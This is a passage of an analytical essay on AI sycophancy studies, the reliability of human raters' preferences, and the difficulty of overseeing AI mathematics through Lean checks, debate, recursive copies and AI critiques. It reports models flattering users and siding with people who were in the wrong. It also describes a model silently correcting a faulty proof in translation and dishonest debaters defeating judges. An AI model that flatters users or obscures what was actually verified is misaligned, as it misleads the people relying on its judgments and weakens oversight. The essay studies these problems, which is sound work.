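*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 11 models with advice from people. The models included versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that their developers have since replaced. For 3,027 general requests for advice, the researchers counted how often an answer explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out answers that took no clear position.

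They report that the models approved 48% more than people did, but this is a gap in percentage points. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title gives the figures for each model. On average, the models approved in about 87% of their clear verdicts and human advisers in 39%, so the models' approval rate was more than twice as high. Most answers from both people and models took no clear position, so these rates describe a minority of the advice.

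A harder test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose top comment said yes, but the models' responses sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging from a branch. GPT-4o's response called the intention to clean up commendable, while the human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their trash home.

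Reddit commenters are only one possible judge. Shaoshuai Meng questioned the study in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI in several roles, including adviser, editor and neutral outside opinion. For example, we might forgive a friend for always taking our side, but not a stranger we had asked for a verdict.

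### What one conversation changed

In two experiments, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man at a family Christmas told his parents, and then his siblings, that his wife was six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. The brother's wife found out and cried for the rest of Christmas. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or, like the Reddit commenters, said the poster was in the wrong. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

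In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the average rating after flattery minus the average rating after criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
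|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varied author | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Willingness to repair combines apologizing, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behavior. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, in which half of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed the effects in the table.

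Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more, and in the first and third experiments they rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher.

It is harder to say which group judged the conflicts better. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had found the person who wrote about the conflict at fault. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a reasonable case. In one example, someone had gone to an ex's art show without telling their partner, who was upset. Some people in this position owe an apology and others don't, but the critical model's replies blamed them all. So part of the gap between the groups could come from criticism that made people too willing to apologize. The experiments had no neutral model to separate this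 from the effect of flattery, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people each had a single conversation with an AI about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so both results can be right. But this result is some reason to suspect that the critical model accounts for part of the gap in the table.

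### Preferences before and after thought

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues wrote a few sentences reflecting on the AI's replies before giving their ratings. The flattering replies therefore still rated higher after a little thought. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between flattery and criticism or reconsidered that choice.

After the live chats, the researchers told participants that the AI's stance was assigned in advance and was not a real judgment. They don't report asking for new ratings then. Some participants might have lowered their ratings, since written comments described the flattering AI as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one (7% and 8% of comments). But new ratings would have tested the informed standard, because participants had just learned something about the AI.

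In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and without labels, and then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI. They were more likely to say their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

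Many people in the first group may have known what they were giving up. Someone who wants to feel understood and has tried the alternatives could think for an hour and make the same choice. The preference doesn't seem to weaken with longer use either. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than those assigned the neutral one did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they may not have connected this with the AI, and using an assistant for three weeks is not the same as reflecting on it.

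Research on how raters reconsider their choices is thin. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. This shows how stable the choices were, but not whether thinking improved them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. That fits the idea that careful reading helps, but easy comparisons may also lead to both agreement and less switching. The interviews for *Label from Somewhere* (2026) came closer to the reflective standard by asking raters whether they would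 have liked to change their rankings after analyzing the text in more detail.

A better test would show people a flattering and a candid reply about their own quarrel. They would choose one, spend time thinking without reading anything new, choose again a few days later, and say whether they stood by the second choice. Another group would choose twice without being asked to think it over, because some people would change their answer anyway.

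### Whether ratings express stable preferences

Some raters may not have a preference that reflection could correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce ratings without a settled opinion. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate each with scores the same person gave to the same answer on different occasions.

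| Category | Where the score comes from | Example | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly | An answer that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
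| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. The 57% applies only to these contradictions, not to all ratings. The classification depends on the researchers' view of which answers could give someone a reason for a preference.

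They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, which drew five raters at a time, 17 verdicts changed when only consistent raters voted and 11 when only inconsistent raters did. It is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6%.

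We can't infer that the new verdicts were better. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of prompts. Someone who distinguishes mild privacy violations from severe ones could therefore look less consistent than someone who scores them all alike. The researchers say it is an open question whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

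We also can't tell from a rater's consistency whether they favor the right answer. Suppose 100 raters compare a flattering and a candid reply to the man who shared his news at Christmas. Forty-five always pick the flattering reply, 25 always pick the candid one, and 30 pick at random. The flattering reply gets 60% of the votes on average, a lead of 0.41 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If we remove the 30 inconsistent raters, it gets 45 of 70 votes, or 64%, and its lead grows to 0.59. If everyone would prefer the candid reply on reflection, removing those raters has raised the error rate from 60% to 64%.

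A consistency test could penalize raters for reflecting. If a rater picks the flattering advice on Monday, thinks about it, and picks the candid advice on Thursday, the two answers are inconsistent. Unless we know why the answer changed, we can't distinguish this rater from one who chose at random.

### Arguments about idealized selves

The reflective and informed standards let an improved version of the rater overrule the real one. The philosopher Peter Railton defended this idea in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. He proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

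Railton's idealized self is an adviser who takes the actual person's limitations into account. In the Christmas case, the adviser would know how the man's sister-in-law felt and how he reacts to criticism. If a blunt reply would only make him defensive, the adviser might want him to get a gentler one that starts by congratulating him. But the adviser knows things the man doesn't, so this argument supports the informed standard more directly than the reflective one.

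David Sobel questioned whether there could be such an adviser in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives fully, we would need to know what each is like from the inside, and living one may make it impossible to appreciate the other. A man whose family has told him hard truths for years might find a flattered life shallow, but after years of flattery he might find his family's honesty cruel. We can't assume that any version of him could experience both lives and compare them fairly.

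Connie Rosati made a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How people interpret a fact depends partly on their personality, so a self who could appreciate all the facts might have a very different character from the actual person. The man at Christmas could reasonably ask why he should defer to someone so unlike him.

Both objections are stronger when the adviser is judging whole lives than when it is comparing two replies about one Christmas, which requires knowing only a few things about one family. They matter more when a developer is deciding what kind of assistant people will confide in for years. But Rosati's question about authority can arise even in the small case, because the man might prefer candor only if he felt his sister-in-law's grief so vividly that it changed his personality. Rosati's 1996 paper *Internalism and the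 Good for a Person* proposed that an idealized self's wishes count only if the actual person, in ordinary good conditions, would care about them. This condition protects the man from an adviser he doesn't recognize, but it could also let him ignore one he ought to listen to.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should prefer the idealized self to the actual one. We trust a working clock more than a broken one because it is more likely to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the clock. Similarly, we might trust the man's judgment more after reflection because he is then more likely to notice that he behaved thoughtlessly. But this assumes that he behaved thoughtlessly whether or not he notices, and that his later preference only helps to reveal it. Enoch's target is the view that our idealized preferences determine what is valuable. People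 who hold it can't say that idealizing helps us find an independent truth, so they need another reason to idealize.

Sobel offered such a reason in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). We want things because of what we think they are like, so better information makes our preferences fit what the things are actually like. Someone who wants an honest opinion and receives praise from a model instructed to agree hasn't got what he wanted. This is a good reply for the informed standard but a weaker one for the reflective standard, because reflection supplies no new facts. Reflection could still help the man realize something he could already have known, such as how angry he would have been in his brother's place.

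A developer can also avoid Enoch's objection by treating reflective choices as evidence of what helps people, instead of claiming that they determine it. This is similar to Coyne's evidence model. But on this approach reflective raters can be wrong too, so the developer needs some other account of what it means to help someone.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that there is always a stable preference to recover. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they criticize colleagues who treat people as rational agents with consistent preferences inside a shell of psychological biases. For example, a diner might want whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. The diner needn't have made any mistake in reasoning, so correcting mistakes wouldn't reveal which dessert they "really" prefer.

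People who reflect on a quarrel may be in the same position. Suppose 100 people first choose flattery. If we then ask them to think about how they felt during the quarrel, 60 still choose it, but if we instead ask them to think about how the other person felt, only 30 do. Under the reflective standard, 40 of the original choices are errors if we ask the first question and 70 are if we ask the second, and both questions seem reasonable.

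Daniel Hausman defended correcting people's preferences in *On the Econ Within* (2016), arguing that economists can do so without believing in an inner rational agent. For ratings, we could cautiously count a choice as an error only if the rater would reverse it under every reasonable way of reflecting. If the 30 people who keep choosing flattery after thinking about the other person would also do so after thinking about themselves, 30 of the original choices are correct and 40 are errors. This seems better than choosing whichever question gives the answer we want, but it leaves the remaining 30 choices unclassified.

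### Harm to the other person

The man's sister-in-law doesn't rate the reply, although it may affect whether he apologizes to her. Suppose the flattering reply is worth 1 to him. The candid reply is worth nothing to him directly, but it would lead to an apology worth 3 to her. If he cares about her interests a fifth as much as his own, he values the candid reply at 0.6 and prefers the flattering one. If he also knows exactly how she feels and has thought about it carefully, his choice is correct under both the reflective and informed standards, even though it is worse for the two of them together.

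Flattery may also influence what he thinks about when he reflects. Cheng and colleagues report that in the live chats, the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical one. Asking him to consider her side might therefore change his mind without giving him any new facts, but only if he cares about her enough.

Under the long-run standard, the judge is the person affected, but a quarrel affects at least two people. The sister-in-law might call the flattering reply a mistake because she never got an apology. But she too has only her own side of the story, and she might favor a reply that blamed him for everything. An impartial judge who gave both people's interests equal weight would choose the candid reply in this example. Similarly, in Railton's *Moral Realism*, the adviser determines what is good for one person,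 but moral rightness depends on the interests of everyone affected.

We could therefore call the man's choice an error under a moral standard. It seems clearer to say that he correctly reported what he wanted, and that the developer still has a good reason not to train an assistant to provide it. Developers already make a similar distinction with harmful requests. Someone who asks for help hacking a neighbor's wifi may be sure they want it, but that doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

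The distinction also affects how developers should respond. If raters would prefer candor after some thought, developers can give them more time. If raters would still choose flattery that harms someone else, more time won't help, and somebody has to represent the other person. Researchers could start by finding out how much flattery harms that person. Cheng and colleagues measured whether participants intended to repair their relationships. A follow-up could ask the participants' partners, friends and relatives whether they received an apology and whether they thought one was due.

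## AI mathematics that few people can check

In most of the cases so far, someone could have identified the error in the answer. The founder only had to hear about the shipping costs, and a reader with enough time could find the sentence that contradicted a false claim about a story. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and for many of them nobody can yet say whether there is a mistake.

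### How much of the work people have checked

The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some come with a *formalization*, a translation of the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is sharing formalizations of "many" of the proofs but gives no number.

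Other counts differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, had checking code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share at 42% four days after the release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November, citing OpenAI's repository. OpenAI may have added formalizations in the first few days, or the counts may treat partial results differently. Either way, most of the results had no complete machine check.

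Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. One of the withdrawn manuscripts contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI had helped formalize the proofs of the ten results it released in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness, but it calls the October manuscripts raw research data.

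Outsiders have confirmed much less. Someone has rerun the Lean check on the most celebrated result, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and, through them, the spacing of the prime numbers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group confirmed the whole release. But International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, and OpenAI mentions only the group's advice on how to publish them.

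Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. thezvi (2026) argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model's own verification must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and have found few. This is reasonable evidence about the papers people have read, but weak evidence about the rest. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible.

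It is unclear how many of the manuscripts any qualified person has read in full. If a specialist can check five pages a day, the 199-page zeta paper would take 40 working days. If the 719 remaining manuscripts average 50 pages, one person would need 7,190 working days, or about 29 years, to check them at the same rate, and no one person knows all the fields involved.

Some of the papers also rely on others in the release. One claims that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and its proof uses two other new results that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three papers independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the full argument has a 73% chance. If a specialist reads the main paper and finds no fault in it, that chance rises only to 81%.

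### What a proof checker settles

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts a proof that has no placeholders for missing steps and no extra axioms, the formal statement follows. The proof's length and the confidence of its prose don't affect the result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a startup, Axiom Math, has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages and which no human had fully understood. People can therefore have good reason to believe a theorem even if they can't follow its proof.

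The backlog may also shrink as formalization gets faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, says formalizing a breakthrough is essentially a separate project from making it and can take enormous effort. But Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November the company's researchers said they could do it in 30 hours.

Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose we want to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version accidentally covers only even numbers that are both above 10 and below 5. No such numbers exist, so the formal statement is true and Lean accepts the proof, but the original problem remains unsolved. This mistake is easy to spot in a single line, but a similar one could go unnoticed in a definition that thousands of lines rely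 on.

The danger varies with the theorem. The formal statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. But they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements in general matched the original problems. Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. It said it had formalized this proof too, but it kept the 1,147 pages private while five physicists examined them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Peter Woit complains in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement does not explain what "existence" means, so outsiders can't tell which theorem the computer checked.

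A successful Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it produced a different proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A rater who saw the faulty proof next to the successful check might well approve the proof. That approval is an error if the rater is judging whether the written proof works, but not if the question is only whether the theorem is true.

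They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. At one point the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

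Lean also can't show whether a theorem was worth proving. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them. If he is right, much of a proof's value depends on somebody understanding it.

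### Asking each judge about two proofs

Suppose raters must choose between two proofs of the same theorem. Proof P is 200 pages long and almost unreadable, but it has been successfully checked in Lean, and everyone agrees that the formal statement matches the theorem. Proof Q is 20 pages long and explains why the theorem is true, but it hasn't been formalized and might contain a gap.

| Judge | Is Proof Q sound? | Which proof is better? |
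|---|---|---|
| An ordinary rater with more time | Can't tell without years of training | No verdict before then |
| Today's specialists | Can probably tell after some weeks | They may disagree |
| The field in ten years | Can very likely tell | A verdict, but by tastes that AI proofs may have shaped |
| A mathematician after reflection | Can't tell if the gap is beyond them | A verdict only once someone has settled whether Q is sound |

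Giving raters more time was a small change when they had three minutes to read a fifteen-minute passage. To check AI mathematics, an ordinary user would first need a mathematical education. Someone who spends six years getting one will probably also acquire a mathematician's tastes, so the informed standard can no longer add knowledge while keeping the rater's values fixed.

Specialists can judge Q, but they don't agree about what makes mathematics good. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the October release began a new era. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. These people could all accept the same theorems and still rank P and Q differently.

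In ten years, mathematicians will have found more of the errors and learned which results led to further work. They may not know which techniques nobody invented because a machine had already solved the problem. Fields medallists, winners of the subject's most famous prize, warned that AI companies could shut down lines of inquiry too early by using open problems as tests for their models.

Reflection won't help a mathematician judge whether Q is sound, because it won't give her the specialist knowledge needed to find a gap. It may help her decide whether she would rather understand a theorem than merely know it is true. If she would, she might prefer Q, provided it is sound. If Q has a gap, it may explain nothing, and she would want P.

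### Verdicts that nobody can collect

To measure an error rate, we need the judge's verdict on a sample of the raters' choices. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues could get this verdict by asking people who had no time limit. If a future model writes a million-page proof that nobody has formalized, the informed judge has to read faster, remember more and live longer than any person. Nobody can measure the error rate in that case, because we can describe such a judge but can't consult one.

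Checking only some of the outputs may not help much. Suppose raters approve many proofs, Lean can check 42% of them, and 2% of those it checks were approved by mistake. The overall error rate is then 0.8% (0.42 × 2%) if all the unchecked proofs are correct, and 58.8% if they are all wrong. We can narrow this range only by assuming that the unchecked proofs resemble the checked ones. As thezvi notes, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew came from the group without Lean proofs, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

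Mathematics is the favorable case because it has proof checkers such as Lean. If an assistant gave the founder a ten-year strategy that no consultant could follow, no comparable tool could check any part of it.

### Judges made from debates, copies and critiques

Researchers have tried to build the missing judge from ordinary people and AI systems. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), for example, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The correct verdict is the one the judge would reach if both systems argued as well as possible.

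Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks a single step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. But an opponent who knows which step is false will point to it, so the judge has to check only that step. Irving and colleagues formalize this with an analogy from computer science. A judge with limited time who works alone can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE). Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger.

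The result assumes that the opponent can find the false step. Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how this assumption can fail. A dishonest debater can present an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it must be wrong somewhere but can't say where. The judge may then side with the dishonest debater. OpenAI missed its sign error in whatever checks it made before publication, so an opposing model might have missed it too.

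Christiano had earlier imagined a judge made from a single person, in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016). The person receives a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The correct verdict is whatever the original person concludes from the copies' answers. With enough copies, each might have to check only one step of a very long proof.

Even careful copies make mistakes. If each of 1,000 copies judges its step correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.004%. If three copies check each step and the majority decides, the chance rises to about 74%. But this calculation assumes that the copies err independently. Copies of one person have the same training and blind spots, so if one of them misjudges a step, all three may, just as a bias that raters share does not average out. Nobody can consult copies of themselves,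 so developers would have to train AI systems to imitate the person, and they could collect verdicts only from the imitation.

An easier method is to have a model write a critique of an answer, which the rater reads before choosing. The correct choice is then the one the rater would make after reading the best possible critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw such critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI critics caught more inserted bugs in code than paid reviewers did, but also flagged bugs that didn't exist.

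Bastounis and colleagues used a critique of this kind. They told GPT-6 Astra which lemma of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them, and in under four minutes it identified the equation and the lines of Lean code that didn't match. They could then examine those lines instead of the whole 166-page proof. In practice, however, raters get the best critique available, not the best possible one. A choice that looks correct with this year's critic may turn out to be an error with next year's, and nobody will know when the verdicts have stopped changing for good.

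Debate, copies and critiques all apply the informed standard, because they increase the rater's ability without changing the rater's values. If the founder would still want praise for her plan after learning everything about it, a thousand copies of her would want it too.

### Tests in which somebody knows the answer

Researchers usually test these methods on questions that experts can answer but the rater can't. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from either a debate between two AI advisers or a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with the single adviser, but by only about 5% for people who started out skeptical of mainstream views on the disease, so it helped least with the raters most likely to hold a misconception.

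*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how the success of supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. Weaker language models tried to supervise stronger ones in four games, and the researchers measured the gap in Elo points, a chess rating scale that works like Bradley-Terry scores. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91%. With the same gap between models, the estimated chance of successful supervision was about 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. The chance fell further when the supervised model was stronger still. No people took part as supervisors, so these figures don't measure how well human raters would do.

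OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research problems from experts who already had the solutions, and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Researchers could give less expert raters the model's attempts at these problems, with and without a debate or critique, and score their judgments against the experts'.

All such tests need a known answer, so they are limited to questions that people have settled, usually with arguments that people can follow. An honest debater discussing COVID-19 can cite published evidence, but a claim whose only known proof runs to 1,000 pages may have no short, checkable argument for or against it. When no expert knows the answer, researchers can still measure raters' agreement and confidence, but neither is a good substitute for accuracy, since raters can confidently agree on a wrong answer.

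Raters with AI help could also judge the unformalized manuscripts now, and researchers could score those judgments whenever a Lean proof appears. This test would not require an expert who already knew the answer. It would leave out the papers that nobody manages to formalize, which probably include most of the faulty ones, and it would not test whether raters can tell which results matter.

### Reflection with a persuasive assistant

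Raters who have to think about a 200-page proof or a ten-year plan will probably want an AI to help them, and we then need to know whether the conclusion is still theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experts were the rival persuaders, so the result doesn't show that an AI can talk mathematicians out of a correct view about mathematics. But it gives us good reason not to assume that people who reflect with an AI reach conclusions independently of it.

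Persuasion can be legitimate, as when an assistant changes the founder's mind by telling her about a cost she had missed. But an assistant that only helps her reflect, without adding any facts, can still influence her by choosing which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each.

We could test for this by randomly giving raters one of two assistants to help them think about the same pair of answers. One assistant is built to favor Answer A and the other to favor Answer B, and neither supplies new facts. If 70% of raters choose A with the first assistant and 35% with the second, then at least 35% of raters would side with whichever assistant they got. Asking raters whether they stand by their choice wouldn't reveal the problem, since people usually stand by what they have come to believe.

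For those raters, the reflective standard gives no independent verdict to compare with the original choice. Removing the assistant would restore their independence, but if the question is hard enough, they would again be unable to assess the answers. Letting two assistants argue might help if they are equally persuasive, but not if the worse answer is easier to argue for, which is most likely when the rater can't check either assistant's claims.

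### Predictions for models that outgrow their raters

Suppose raters choose a flattering answer that contains a flaw over a candid answer that doesn't. We can't tell from today's votes whether they missed the flaw or wanted the flattery anyway, but the two explanations lead to different predictions as flaws become harder to see.

Let d be the chance that a rater notices the flaw, and let e be the share of raters who would choose the flattering answer even if they knew about it. Everyone else chooses the candid answer if they notice the flaw. If they don't notice it, they choose the flattering answer with probability a. The flattering answer's share of the votes is then

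e + (1 − e) × (1 − d) × a

and only the second part consists of errors under the informed standard. The table uses a = 80% and compares e = 0, where missing information is the whole problem, with e = 25%.

| Chance of noticing the flaw (d) | Votes for flattery if e = 0 | Votes for flattery if e = 25% | Informed errors if e = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 31% | 6% |
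| 50% | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| 0% | 80% | 85% | 60% |

As models become more capable than their raters, d should fall and errors from missing information should become more common. With e = 25%, the flattering answer wins a majority once raters notice fewer than about 58% of the flaws, and a reward model that fits the votes will then start to favor it. Better checking reverses this. A perfect checker, able to verify business plans as Lean verifies proofs, would remove every informed error in the table.

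Better checking would not remove the votes of people who want the flattery anyway. If they make up 25% of raters (e = 25%), the flattering answer gets only their votes under perfect checking and loses. If they make up 60%, it wins however good the checker is. If these people would also stand by their choice after reflection, their votes are not errors under either the informed or the reflective standard, and a developer who wants to train against the flattery needs a reason other than rater error.

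Existing results partly support both explanations. The crowdworkers in the study by Sharma and colleagues did worse on harder misconceptions, as the missing-information explanation predicts. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, many of the people who picked the sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives may have wanted the flattery anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show raters a reliable list of each answer's flaws. The share who still choose the flattering answer estimates e. Researchers could then repeat the test with harder tasks. If the raters who switch away from the flattering answer after seeing the list had lacked information, more should switch as the tasks get harder.

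The prediction for e is less secure, because e may not stay constant. A model that gets better at hiding its mistakes will probably also get better at giving people praise they like, and perhaps at persuading them that they were right to want it. The flattering answer would then win a larger share of votes under perfect checking with each generation of models, although none of those votes would be errors under the informed standard.
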